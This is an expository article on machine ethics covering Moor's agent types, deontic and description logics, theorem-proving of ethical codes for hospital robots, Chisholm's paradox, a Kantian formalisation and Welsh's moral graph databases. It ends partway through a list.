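# Moral algorithms for autonomous agents: deontic logic, knowledge graphs and consequence evaluation

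## What a machine needs in order to reason about right and wrong

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines follow ethical principles in their own decisions. It is a branch of the ethics of artificial intelligence, most of which is about people, including what engineers should build, what companies may do with data, and who is responsible for an accident. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes machine ethics from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers rather than what the machines themselves do.

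For a long time, designers did not have to build ethics into their machines. Dennis and Slavkovik note in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that an industrial robot can crush a person but works in a closed-off space that only trained staff enter. The machines that did share space with the public, such as pool cleaners, were too weak to hurt anyone. A self-driving car or a robot that helps an old person at home is strong enough to do harm and is not closed off from people. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of people build the parts of a modern system, and perhaps none of them can foresee how the whole will respond to a new situation. If the designers cannot settle every moral question beforehand, the machine has to settle some of them while it is running.

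### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machines differ in the kind of ethics they contain as well as the amount. Most of the field uses the classification from James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The robot jockeys of Qatar also qualify, because they reduced the exploitation of children as camel riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance and pays out the right amount, although its code contains no statement about honesty.

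An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them to reason. It applies general principles to the situation and resolves conflicts between them. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a chess program, which represents the board, works out the legal moves and computes its next one. A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

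Moor recommends explicit agents as the target for research, because they are sophisticated enough to be useful and "not so sophisticated that they might never exist". However, Moor (2007) allows in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that he never defines a moral agent, so people can argue about whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind.

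Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicit agents where these are sufficient, since engineers can check an implicit agent's moral choices while they are still building it. They argue for explicit agents in settings too unpredictable or too complex for such checks.

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, preserve yourself, in that order of priority) were an early set of rules for machines, and researchers still program robots with them. Zhong and colleagues describe two early working programs, Truth-Teller (1994), which compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and SIROCCO (2003), which retrieved relevant codes and past cases for problems in engineering ethics. Neither reached a verdict of its own. In 2005 a symposium of AAAI, the American association for artificial intelligence, gathered the early attempts, including a paper on mechanised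 deontic logic. Logic-based programs and programs that score outcomes followed, and by 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues had found 48 ethical machines in the literature. During the same period, researchers built large collections of human judgments. The Moral Machine experiment of 2018 alone gathered over 40 million decisions about unavoidable car accidents. Machine learning has since largely displaced the case-comparison methods of the 1990s.

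### Duties, outcomes and two trolley cases

Two families of moral theory supply most of the principles. In deontology, rules and duties determine whether an action is right, so a lie is wrong because it breaks a duty of honesty, even if some good comes of it. In consequentialism, an action's results determine whether it is right. Under utilitarianism, the best-known form, the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Programmers tend to write duties as logic and results as numbers. The consequentialist approach may be more popular, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to how easily a designer can modify it. A third family, virtue ethics, is based on what a person of good character would do and has proved harder to code.

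Philippa Foot's trolley problem of 1967 shows where duties and results come apart. Two versions of it serve as test problems for moral programs.

In the *Switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track. One person on the side track will die if the bystander does so.

In the *Footbridge* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. The bystander can save the five only by pushing the man into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it and he will die.

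In the trolley problem, anyone who only counts deaths would both throw the switch and push the man, since one death is fewer than five. Most people accept throwing the switch but reject pushing the man, so a program that matches their judgments must consider more than the number of deaths.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, argues against an obvious candidate rule, that killing one is worse than letting five die. In Foot's original story, the driver makes the choice and kills the five if he does nothing, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. The rule would therefore forbid the bystander to throw the switch, but Thomson thinks he is permitted to.

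She then considers a different test, whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. A computer could run something close to this test. The agent could still have saved them in Switch, because an empty side track works just as well, but not in Footbridge, where the man's body stops the trolley. Thomson finds even this test too simple. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them, the agent does need that person. Yet she cannot believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference.

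### Where the rules come from

Someone has to put the principles into the machine. The usual names for the methods go back to *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005).

In *top-down* design, people choose a moral theory or a code of conduct in advance and translate it into rules in a formal language, which the program applies to cases. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can then trace it back to the rule that produced it. However, people have to encode all the relevant information by hand, and Zhong and colleagues found few complete implementations in real-life settings. The approach is also rigid. Allen and colleagues describe a "bounded morality", which works as long as situations stay within what the designers predicted.

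In *bottom-up* design, the program learns from examples of good and bad conduct. Zhong and colleagues report that one group trained its models on *Goofus and Gallant*, an educational comic strip for children whose characters model bad and good behaviour. A trained program can judge a situation that nobody foresaw, but it is much harder to find out why it reached its verdict. This is a drawback because people want reasons for moral judgments. Allen and colleagues also worry that this kind of learning, which has been compared to a child's upbringing, is not very reliable even with children.

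A *hybrid* design combines the two. In GenEth, one of the systems that Dennis and Slavkovik survey, professional ethicists supply input and a learning program turns it into a principle for weighing duties against each other. The program then scores two options on each ethically relevant feature, such as privacy or safety, and applies the principle to choose between them. Because the principle is stated explicitly, GenEth can cite it to explain a choice. The boundaries between the three labels are loose, and careful readers may well classify the same system differently.

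### Must, may and must not

Written rules need a vocabulary, and the core of it is small. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Write O(A) for "the agent must do A", P(A) for "the agent may do A" and F(A) for "the agent must not do A". A designer who has any one of these and the word "not" can define the other two:

| Statement | Using obligation | Using permission | Using prohibition |
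|---|---|---|---|
| must do A | O(A) | not P(not A) | F(not A) |
| may do A | not O(not A) | P(A) | not F(A) |
| must not do A | O(not A) | not P(A) | F(A) |

Take a household robot and an open safety gate at the top of the stairs. "The robot must close the gate" amounts to "the robot may not leave the gate unclosed", and also to "leaving the gate unclosed is forbidden". A program therefore needs to store only one kind of norm and can compute the rest. (The axioms of standard deontic logic, which govern how obligations combine, are a separate matter from these definitions.)

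In conversation, "may" suggests a free choice, but in standard deontic logic an agent also may do whatever it must do. An action A is optional when both P(A) and P(not A) hold. If permission is only the absence of a prohibition, a robot may do everything its designers forgot to forbid. Some systems therefore permit an action only when a rule expressly allows it.

### Networks, ontologies and knowledge graphs

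"Close the gate if a child is near the stairs" is no use to a program that has no representation of children, gates or stairs. One of the oldest ways to provide it is the semantic network, a graph whose nodes stand for concepts or things and whose labelled links stand for relations between them. Here is a small one, with an arrow for each link:

- Mia → *is a* → toddler
- toddler → *is a* → child
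- child → *needs* → supervision
- Mia → *is near* → stairs
- stairs → *has part* → gate

A program can follow the links from Mia to toddler to child to supervision and conclude that Mia needs supervision. Diagrams of such links are appealing in large part because people find them easy to draw and read.

In the 1970s critics, notably William Woods, complained that the links had no fixed meaning. The first *is a* above puts an individual into a class, while the next puts a whole class inside a larger one. Adding the harmless-sounding link "toddler → *is a* → stage of development" leads, by the same path-following, to the conclusion that Mia is a stage of development. The *needs* link is also ambiguous. It could mean that every child needs supervision, that children typically do, or that needing it is part of what makes someone a child. The program had only the label, which did not specify the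 meaning intended by the person who drew the network.

Description logics were the answer. They are a family of decidable logics that give class-and-relation networks an exact meaning. A class stands for a set of things and a relation for a set of pairs, and the two uses of *is a* get different notation:

- Toddler(Mia): Mia is a member of the class of toddlers.
- Toddler ⊑ Child: every toddler is a child.
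- Child ⊑ ∃supervisedBy.Adult: every child has at least one adult who supervises them.

"Decidable" means that some procedure always finishes with a correct yes or no. A program called a reasoner runs this procedure to derive what follows from a set of statements or to check that they don't contradict each other. Designers restrict the language to guarantee decidability, because unrestricted first-order logic is undecidable.

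An ontology, in the computing sense, is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, and the statements about toddlers and children above are a fragment of one. Ontologies are commonly written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is based on a description logic and became a web standard in 2004. A knowledge graph is in effect a large semantic network. It stores facts as labelled links between entities, and programs can query and reason over them. The name caught on after Google used it for its own graph in 2012. Roughly, the graph holds the facts ("Mia is near the stairs"), the ontology defines what "near" and "stairs" mean, and the description logic determines what follows. Some knowledge graphs lack a careful ontology, which leaves them open to the old complaint that the links have no precise meaning.

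Description logic was designed to express what is the case, so using it for ethics also requires some way to express what ought to be the case. The third formula means that every child has a supervisor, not that every child ought to have one. If a toddler has no known supervisor, a reasoner will infer that some unnamed adult is watching her. If the data include the fact that nobody is watching her, the reasoner will report a contradiction, when a moral program should report that someone has failed in a duty.

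### Five steps from situation to action

Most programs in this field carry out some or all of five steps: they represent the situation, detect the rules that apply, predict outcomes, resolve conflicts and choose an action. Suppose the household robot is carrying coffee to Anna, who asked for it, and passes her daughter Mia crawling towards the stairs, where the gate is open.

The robot first has to *represent the situation*. It must turn pixels from its cameras into statements the moral part of the program can use, such as "Mia is a toddler", "Mia is near the stairs", "the gate is open" and "Anna has asked for coffee". Many designs assume that these statements are complete and correct. Dennis and Slavkovik find this assumption throughout the literature, though it is seldom stated. It is a big assumption, because a robot that mistakes Mia for a large doll will choose the wrong action even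 if its reasoning is flawless.

Next it must *detect the rules that apply*. Three of its stored rules match: do what Anna asks, prevent harm to children, and do not pick up a child without a parent's consent. The last two rules are about children and the facts are about a toddler, so the program can match them only if it can use the ontology to infer that toddlers are children.

To *predict outcomes*, the robot considers what each available action would lead to. It can walk on, close the gate, or lift Mia away from the stairs. Suppose its designers score a fall at −100, the fright of being grabbed at −5 and late coffee at −1. If the chance of a fall is one in five when the robot walks on, that action has an expected value of 0.2 × −100 = −20. Closing the gate scores −1 and lifting Mia −6, assuming either action removes the danger. Jeremy, a utilitarian program from 2005 that Zhong and colleagues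 describe, made a similar calculation of pleasure and displeasure for everyone affected. Its user supplied all the numbers, and someone must supply the robot's too.

The robot has to *resolve conflicts* between its rules. If it brings the coffee at once, it leaves Mia by the stairs. A common approach is to rank the rules. ETHAN, a system in Dennis and Slavkovik's survey, selects the plan whose violations are least serious and, if plans are equally serious, the one with the fewest violations. If preventing harm ranks above obedience, it overrides the request for coffee. A rule that can be overridden in this way is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds until a stronger consideration appears.

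Then the robot has to choose. Closing the gate has the best score, and the only rule it breaks is the one about the coffee, for a minute. The action with the best results is also the one that best fits the robot's duties, as is true in most of daily life.

Now suppose the gate is broken. The robot can only walk on, which scores −20, or lift Mia, which scores −6 but breaks the rule against picking her up. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the program may never violate, from soft ones, which it sometimes may. If the rule is soft, the robot lifts her. If it is hard, no action on the robot's list is acceptable, because lifting her is forbidden and walking on breaks the duty to prevent harm. The designers then need to have given it another option, such as calling Anna. Allen and colleagues raise that possibility, but wonder whether a machine that refers every difficult case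 to a human is autonomous enough to be worth having.

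## Two hospital robots: proving what an ethical code guarantees

A robot that calls Anna whenever its rules run out is at least predictable. In a hospital, people would also want to know, before a robot starts work, that its rules will never lead it to do something terrible.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006) that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. Their main reason was that people could trust such robots more, because a proof covers every case that fits its premises, while a robot that behaves well in a thousand trials may still behave badly in the next one. If the automated reasoning cannot settle a case, the robots stop and wait for human overseers to decide.

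### Two patients and four codes

The example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, then fourteen years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after patient H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose medication is very expensive.

Each robot can do one bad thing. R1 can switch off H1's life support without authorisation, so that her organs can save five people who would otherwise die soon. R2 can delay H2's medication to save the hospital money. R1's choice resembles the Footbridge case because both involve using one person's body as the means of saving five.

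The example has four candidate codes:

- **J**, a harsh utilitarian code: R1 ought to terminate life support.
- **J\***: everything in J, and R2 ought to delay the medication.
- **O**, which is closer to common sense: R2 ought not to delay the medication.
- **O\***: everything in O, and R1 ought not to terminate life support.

(The English gloss of J\* in the paper assigns the delay to R1, while the formula assigns it to R2. A theorem prover works from the formula.)

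The two robots' choices combine into four outcomes:

| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives medication | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays medication | − (bad) |
| terminates life support | gives medication | −! (very bad) |
| terminates life support | delays medication | −!! (worst) |

Bringsjord and colleagues rank the outcomes with symbols instead of numbers to avoid presupposing utilitarianism. They can prove that the best outcome follows when code O\* is in force, but not when J, J\* or O is. Code O handles the medication acceptably but does not forbid R1 from killing its patient.

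Their formulas come from a logic of agency by the philosopher John Horty, which can express "R1 ought to see to it that life support continues". They also have to assume that the robots do whatever they have a stringent obligation to do. (An obligation is stringent, in their sense, if the robot ought to see to it that it has the obligation.) Without some such assumption, the proof would show only what the robots ought to do, not what they actually do.

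### Ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, is simpler than Horty's because it has no agents, only states of affairs that ought to be the case. This section uses □P for "it ought to be that P", instead of the usual OP, because one of the codes is named O, and ◇P for "it is permissible that P". The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

The logic has three kinds of axiom:

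- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic, such as P ∨ ¬P;
- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), so that obligations carry over to whatever they require;
- □P → ¬□¬P, so that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The logic has two rules of inference. The first lets us infer Q from P and P → Q. The second lets us infer □P if P is a theorem, meaning that the logic proves P without further premises. We therefore can't use the second rule to go from "the hospital is short of money" to "the hospital ought to be short of money".

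Logicians interpret these formulas using possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things might be. Each world has *ideal alternatives*, the worlds in which everything that ought to be the case is the case. □P is true at a world if P is true in all of its ideal alternatives, and ◇P is true if P is true in at least one.

The axiom that rules out conflicts corresponds to seriality, the requirement that every world have at least one ideal alternative. If a world had none, P would be true in all its ideal alternatives, simply because there would be none where P was false, and the same would hold for ¬P. Everything would then be both obligatory and forbidden in that world, and nothing would be permitted.

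The logic deliberately omits the principle that whatever ought to be true is true (□P → P), because it would mean that nobody ever does wrong. A world therefore need not be one of its own ideal alternatives. In the logic of necessity, by contrast, whatever is necessary is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out.

### From obligations to links in a network

Few theorem provers exist for deontic logic, but there are fast ones for description logic. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, showed how to use one for the other. Their target is ALC, a basic description logic, and the translation goes symbol by symbol:

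| Deontic logic | ALC | Class of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| ¬P | ¬P | worlds where P is false |
| P ∧ Q | P ⊓ Q | worlds where both are true |
| P ∨ Q | P ⊔ Q | worlds where at least one is true |
| □P | ∀r.P | worlds whose ideal alternatives are all P-worlds |
| ◇P | ∃r.P | worlds with at least one ideal alternative that is a P-world |

The nodes of the network now stand for whole worlds instead of children and gates, and the relation r links each world to its ideal alternatives. Seriality becomes the general statement ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤, where ⊤ is the class of all worlds. Logicians had known since 1991 that, apart from seriality, the two notations differ only in their symbols.

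This avoids the contradiction over the unsupervised toddler. The statement ∀r.Supervised describes only ideal alternatives, so it can be true of a world where nobody is watching her. A program can store this statement alongside the fact that she is unsupervised, and infer that someone has failed in a duty.

To apply the method to the hospital, Furbach and colleagues rewrite the four codes in standard deontic logic and put each robot's name inside the description of its action. They justify this with an earlier claim that Horty's logic is not essentially different from the standard one. With "terminate" for R1's action and "delay" for R2's, code O\* comes to three formulas:

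- O\* → O
- O → □¬delay
- O\* → □¬terminate

In ALC the last of these becomes ¬O\* ⊔ ∀r.¬terminate. A further formula defines the best outcome: ¬terminate ∧ ¬delay → best. Because a rule about outcomes ought to hold in ideal worlds too, they add a copy of it with □ in front. (They also tried a neater version that states the outcome rules once, as general truths about all worlds.)

The prover works by refutation. To find out whether O\* guarantees the best outcome, the researchers add the assumption that O\* is in force and the assumption ◇¬best, which means that some ideal world lacks the best outcome. If the combination is impossible, the guarantee holds. The reasoning runs as follows:

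1. O\* holds in some world, call it *a*, so O holds there too.
2. All ideal alternatives of *a* are therefore worlds without termination and without delay.
3. By the added assumption, *a* has an ideal alternative *b* where "best" is false.
4. Neither robot misbehaves in *b*, so the rule about outcomes makes "best" true there.
5. "Best" is both true and false in *b*, which is impossible.

The program that does this is Hyper, a theorem prover for first-order logic that can also decide several description logics. A separate step first converts the ALC formulas into simple if-then clauses, which Hyper takes as input. Hyper then tries to build a model of the clauses world by world, branching wherever a clause allows alternatives and closing a branch at a contradiction. For O\* every branch closes, so no model exists and the code guarantees the best outcome.

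J, J\* and O all failed the test. In a surviving model for O, *b* can be a world where H2 gets her medication and R1 switches off the life support. Under J, R1 switches it off in every ideal world, where "ideal" means only that the code in force has been obeyed. Under J\*, R2 also delays the medication in every ideal world, so a prover could show just as rigorously that J\* guarantees the worst outcome.

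The outcome symbols have no built-in order either. The prover treats +!! and −!! as arbitrary names, and the formulas allow both to be true in the same world. The best outcome would therefore count as *compatible* with J\*, because no formula rules it out. The designers would have to add a formula that makes the outcomes mutually exclusive.

Hyper took 0.048 seconds for the O\* refutation, or about 2.6 seconds including conversion into clauses. Pellet, a reasoner for web ontologies, took about 2.5 seconds on the same problem. Ordinary ontology software can therefore handle the translated codes, but an example with two robots and two actions is too small to show how well the method would work in a real hospital.

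### When somebody has already failed

Bringsjord and colleagues saw a more serious problem than speed. Even if the robots never break a rule, the people who work with them will, and the robots must then know what to do next. A duty that applies only because another duty has been broken is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause trouble for deontic logic. Here is Chisholm's paradox in the version that Bringsjord and colleagues give, about a human surgeon called Jones:

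- Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery.
- It ought to be that, if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he is going to.
- If Jones does not perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
- Jones does not perform the surgery.

These sentences are consistent, and something like them has probably been true in a real hospital. None of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic the obvious formulas are □operate, □(operate → tell), ¬operate → □¬tell, and ¬operate. They lead to a contradiction in a few steps:

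1. From □(operate → tell), the axiom about carrying obligations over gives □operate → □tell.
2. Since □operate is given, □tell follows.
3. From ¬operate → □¬tell and ¬operate, □¬tell follows.
4. Jones both ought to tell the patient and ought not to, which the axiom against conflicts rules out.

Perhaps the fault lies in the encoding, since the two "if" sentences have different shapes. A conditional duty can go inside the box, as in □(P → Q), or outside it, as in P → □Q. Trying every combination gives this:

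| If he operates, he tells | If he doesn't, he doesn't tell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| □(operate → tell) | ¬operate → □¬tell | contradiction |
| □(operate → tell) | □(¬operate → ¬tell) | the rule for not operating is redundant |
| operate → □tell | ¬operate → □¬tell | the rule for operating is redundant |
| operate → □tell | □(¬operate → ¬tell) | both rules are redundant |

If a rule is redundant, its formula has lost the content of the English sentence. In the version with both rules inside the box, Jones operates in every ideal world, so "if he does not operate, then X" is trivially true in all of them, whatever X is. The same premises therefore prove that if he does not operate, he ought to rob the patient. They also still yield □tell, so Jones ought to tell the patient that he is going to operate, even though he is not.

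When both rules are written outside the □ operator, □operate and □¬tell follow. This means that in every ideal world Jones operates without telling the patient, which the rule about telling was supposed to prevent.

Furbach and colleagues ran these tests on a version about theft, in which a thief ought to be punished. Hyper found the contradiction in 0.03 seconds, again not counting the conversion. They also describe an automatic test for redundancy, which removes a rule, adds its negation and checks whether the set becomes inconsistent. If it does, the rule already followed from the others. Both tests would help anyone who maintains a long code of conduct, but they don't fix the problems they find. Of the encodings they consider, they prefer the one with both rules outside the box. It is consistent, and it lets a program infer □Q from P and P → □Q, which the program could not do from P and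 □(P → Q).

That choice also has a drawback, which *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) illustrates with a bar where nobody under 21 may drink beer. The rule is written as under-21 → □¬beer, where □ means "ought". Given a customer who is 19, a program can infer that she ought not to be drinking beer. Given a customer with a beer, it cannot infer that she ought not to be under 21, because the □ blocks the usual backwards step. Furbach and Schon had to add the reversed rule by hand. Such cases lend some support to Sean Welsh's claim that the way a designer represents a problem matters more than the choice of logic.

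No placement of the box solves Chisholm's paradox, however. Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, but it doesn't rank the non-ideal ones. Jones is already in a non-ideal world, so what he should do now depends on that ranking.

### Duties with conditions

Dyadic deontic logic starts from that question. It replaces "B ought to be" with a two-place operator, O(B | A), which means that B ought to be the case given A. It also orders the worlds from better to worse. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023), O(B | A) is true if the best A-worlds are all B-worlds.

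For Jones, one suitable ranking is:

1. he operates and tells the patient;
2. he operates without telling the patient;
3. he does not operate and does not tell the patient that he will;
4. he does not operate but tells the patient that he will.

The best worlds overall are ones where he operates, so he ought to operate. The best worlds where he operates are ones where he tells the patient, and the best worlds where he does not operate are ones where he keeps quiet. All of Chisholm's sentences are true together, and none is redundant, because a different ranking could make any one of the duties false while the others stayed true.

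Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, describe a related puzzle in a household setting. A robot should leave an expensive old vase alone, but if it must move the vase, it should be gentle. In standard deontic logic, a duty to move the vase gently implies a duty to move it, so the robot ends up with a duty to do what it ought not to do. Claßen and Delgrande use conditional duties to rank the situations an agent could reach, and the agent uses this ranking to guide its planning. The robot should leave the vase alone if it can, and otherwise prefer gentle ways of moving it.

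With this repair, the designer must also decide how the program determines which facts count as given. In the ranking above, O(tell | anything at all) is still true, because Jones tells the patient in the best worlds overall. The duty to keep quiet holds only given that he does not operate. If the patient has already gone home, the program should clearly treat Jones's refusal as settled, but if he is merely reluctant and the patient is still on the table, doing so would excuse him too easily from operating.

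Dyadic logic is one of several repairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also discusses proposals that change the meaning of "if", add actions and agents, or attach times to duties. Horty has worked on defeasible rules.

### Kant in a theorem prover

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) automates Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, the rule that people should act only on principles they could at the same time will everyone to follow. Singh added the formula as an axiom to an existing version of dyadic deontic logic in Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover in which users can define their own logics. The addition took about 100 lines of code.

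What Kant evaluates is a maxim, the principle on which a person acts. Singh represents it as three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. One example is "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". The formalisation then goes through a chain of definitions:

- A person *wills* a maxim if, in every world, they do A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is *effective* for a person if G comes about exactly when they will the maxim.
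- A maxim is *not universalizable* if it stops being effective once everyone wills it.
- The axiom: a well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, on which a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose if everybody adopted it. On an older reading, a maxim is wrong only if it would become impossible to act on if everybody adopted it. It is hard to explain on that reading why violence is wrong, since killing remains possible however many people do it.

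To prove that lying is wrong, Singh defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is false and that achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. The proof also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The liar's goal would then fail, so the axiom prohibits the lie. A joke may also be knowingly false, but its goal is amusement, which does not require belief, so Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

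A harder case is the murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Critics of Kant complain that his theory forbids a lie even here. Korsgaard replies that the lie is permissible because the murderer is hiding his own intentions, so the person who answers the door is lying to a liar. Isabelle proves the same conclusion, but according to a comment in Singh's code, the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions about belief that Singh took from Korsgaard's argument.

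Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit violence. The new formalisation passes all eight, an earlier one by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the dyadic logic without any Kantian axiom passes none. Singh adjusted the new formalisation using these tests while building it, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks.

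Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, confirmed that the axiom does not already follow from the logic and does not make it inconsistent. An early version was inconsistent because it allowed maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore restricted the axiom to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not contain the act or the goal.

The formula for "well-formed" may do more than that. It requires ¬(C → A) and ¬(C → G) in every world, and an ordinary logical conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. On this reading, a maxim is well-formed only if its circumstances hold in every world and the person never acts on it. "Everyone wills it" is then always false, so "if everyone willed it, it would fail" is trivially true, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. The proofs that jokes and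 the lie to the murderer are permissible would then be in doubt. A consistency check would not expose the mistake, because a rule that forbids too much can still be consistent.

Someone also has to write the maxim. A man might adopt the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. This seems to pass Kant's test, because hardly anyone else could act on it. Excluding such maxims requires judging which circumstances are morally relevant, and Singh leaves that to future work, along with translating real situations into maxims.

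### What the hospital would know

If a hospital installs code O\* relying on Hyper's proof, its managers know that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world. It also occurs in the real world if both robots follow the code and the rules about outcomes are true there. No amount of testing could establish this. Whenever someone amends the code, the managers can also recheck the proof and find out whether the amendment makes the code inconsistent.

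The proof does not show that the rules about outcomes are true. A power cut could kill H1 even if neither robot does anything wrong. The proof also does not show that R1 will recognise the life-support switch or that its motors will carry out the action it chooses. Nor does it show that O\* is a good code, since people chose O\* because they already preferred its outcome.

It is also uncertain how far such proofs will scale. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a realistic code and its background knowledge would need at most four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle, but they conceded that proofs take longer to find in richer logics. Tools for logics of agency like Horty's have since improved. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a proof-search algorithm that checks for loops so that the search always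 ends.

Every such proof must start from an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend that nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations if ethicists and computer scientists cannot state the governing principles in clear English.

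## Welsh's moral graphs: duties first, ranked values when duties clash

The prover that checked the hospital codes processes "terminate" and "delay" only as symbols. Its input doesn't include the fact that switching off life support can stop a patient's breathing, or the reason that would be bad. The people who wrote the codes used this knowledge when they chose what to forbid. Sean Welsh, who studied robot ethics at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, wants to put it into the machine. In *Formalizing Complex Normative Decisions with Predicate Logic and Graph Databases* (Welsh, 2017), he argues that designers should do the critical work in the knowledge representation and can then use a simpler logic. He also wrote a book about robots that use force, *Ethics and Security Automata* (Welsh, 2018), and a doctoral thesis on the method, *Exploratory moral code* (Welsh, 2019).

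### Four kinds of link

Welsh proposes to store moral knowledge in a graph database, whose links express four kinds of relation:

| Relation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| classification | which class something belongs to | Puss is a cat |
| state-act-state transition | which act turns one state into another | closing the window turns "window open" into "window closed" |
| causation | what a state leads to | being submerged leaves an infant's need for air unmet, which causes death |
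| evaluation | which acts and states are good or bad | a dead infant is bad compared with a living one |

Suppose a robot is on its way to buy milk and passes a pond where an infant is drowning. (Welsh uses a similar case in *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021), a podcast interview.) Nobody has told the robot to rescue anyone. With all four relations in its graph, it could still work out what to do:

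1. The thing in the pond is a human infant.
2. The infant is submerged, so it cannot get air and will die.
3. Pulling the infant out turns "submerged" into "on the bank", which does not lead to death.
4. A living infant is better than a dead one, so pulling it out is better than walking on.

No single link contains the verdict, and the designers can reuse the links in other scenarios. For example, the causal link about air also applies to a bath or a swimming pool.

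People rarely need to go through these steps. Welsh told Bartneck that nobody needs a rule to learn that hot objects hurt, because people learn this through their nervous systems. Robots feel no pleasure or pain, so someone has to write down even obvious evaluations. For example, a robot should empty the bedpan of a patient who can't get to the toilet, but it has to be able to derive that leaving the pan full has bad consequences.

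The causal links can form a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. If the graph is finite, a program that follows causes forward through it will always stop.

### Duties as if-then rules

Most decisions don't require a search through causes. Welsh handles them with "reactive duties", which are if-then rules that apply as soon as their conditions are true. Bartneck asked him what a robot should do if a man orders an alcoholic drink but his partner tells it not to pour one, because she thinks he has had enough. Welsh's answer amounts to a rule like this:

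- For every person x: if x asks for alcohol, and x is a minor, intoxicated or disorderly, then Forbidden(serve alcohol to x).

If the robot can tell whether the man is drunk, it can use the rule to decide whom to obey without predicting what another drink would do to him. Welsh likes such rules partly because they reduce computation.

Welsh's "deontic predicate logic" is non-modal. It treats "forbidden" as an ordinary predicate, like "minor", and has no operators like the □ of standard deontic logic. *A Framework for Deontic Reasoning in Predicate Logic*, a Georgetown University dissertation, gives two reasons for the same choice. First, operators attach to sentences about states of affairs, but people usually talk about duties to perform actions, and a predicate can apply to an action's name. Second, philosophers are more familiar with predicate logic than with modal logic.

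In standard deontic logic, it is a contradiction for Jones the surgeon to have a duty to tell his patient something and a duty not to. When duties are written as predicates, these can be two facts about two named actions, and they contradict each other only if the designer adds an axiom ruling out the combination. This suits Welsh's method, which lets duties clash and resolves the conflicts afterwards. However, the program also loses some useful inferences. If a robot has a duty to close the gate and bring the coffee, the program can't infer a duty to close the gate until someone writes a rule for it.

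Later work on a different set of rules supports the view that simple norms need only simple logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates rules of conduct for robots into classical logic. In one example, *o* stands for the obligation to open the curtains. A program checks whether the rule and the facts together entail *o*, and if they do, the robot starts planning how to open them. Specialised deontic logics are still valuable for more complex norms, according to the paper. Reasoning with the translated rules is also NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every set of them.

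### When duties clash

Welsh compares his reactive duties to the "prima facie duties" that the philosopher W. D. Ross described in 1930. Ross held that people have several basic duties, each binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it, and he left the weighing to the intuitions of thoughtful, well-educated people. A program needs a procedure for this, so Welsh has it compute an ordering in which A ≻ B means "A is better than B".

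The ordering has two ingredients. *Moral force* is a simple, approximate measure of how much good or bad an option involves, much like utility in classic utilitarianism. *Lexical priority*, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, ranks kinds of good so that the higher kind always comes first. Welsh has six kinds, which he calls tiers:

1. fairness
2. autonomy
3. basic physical needs
4. basic social needs
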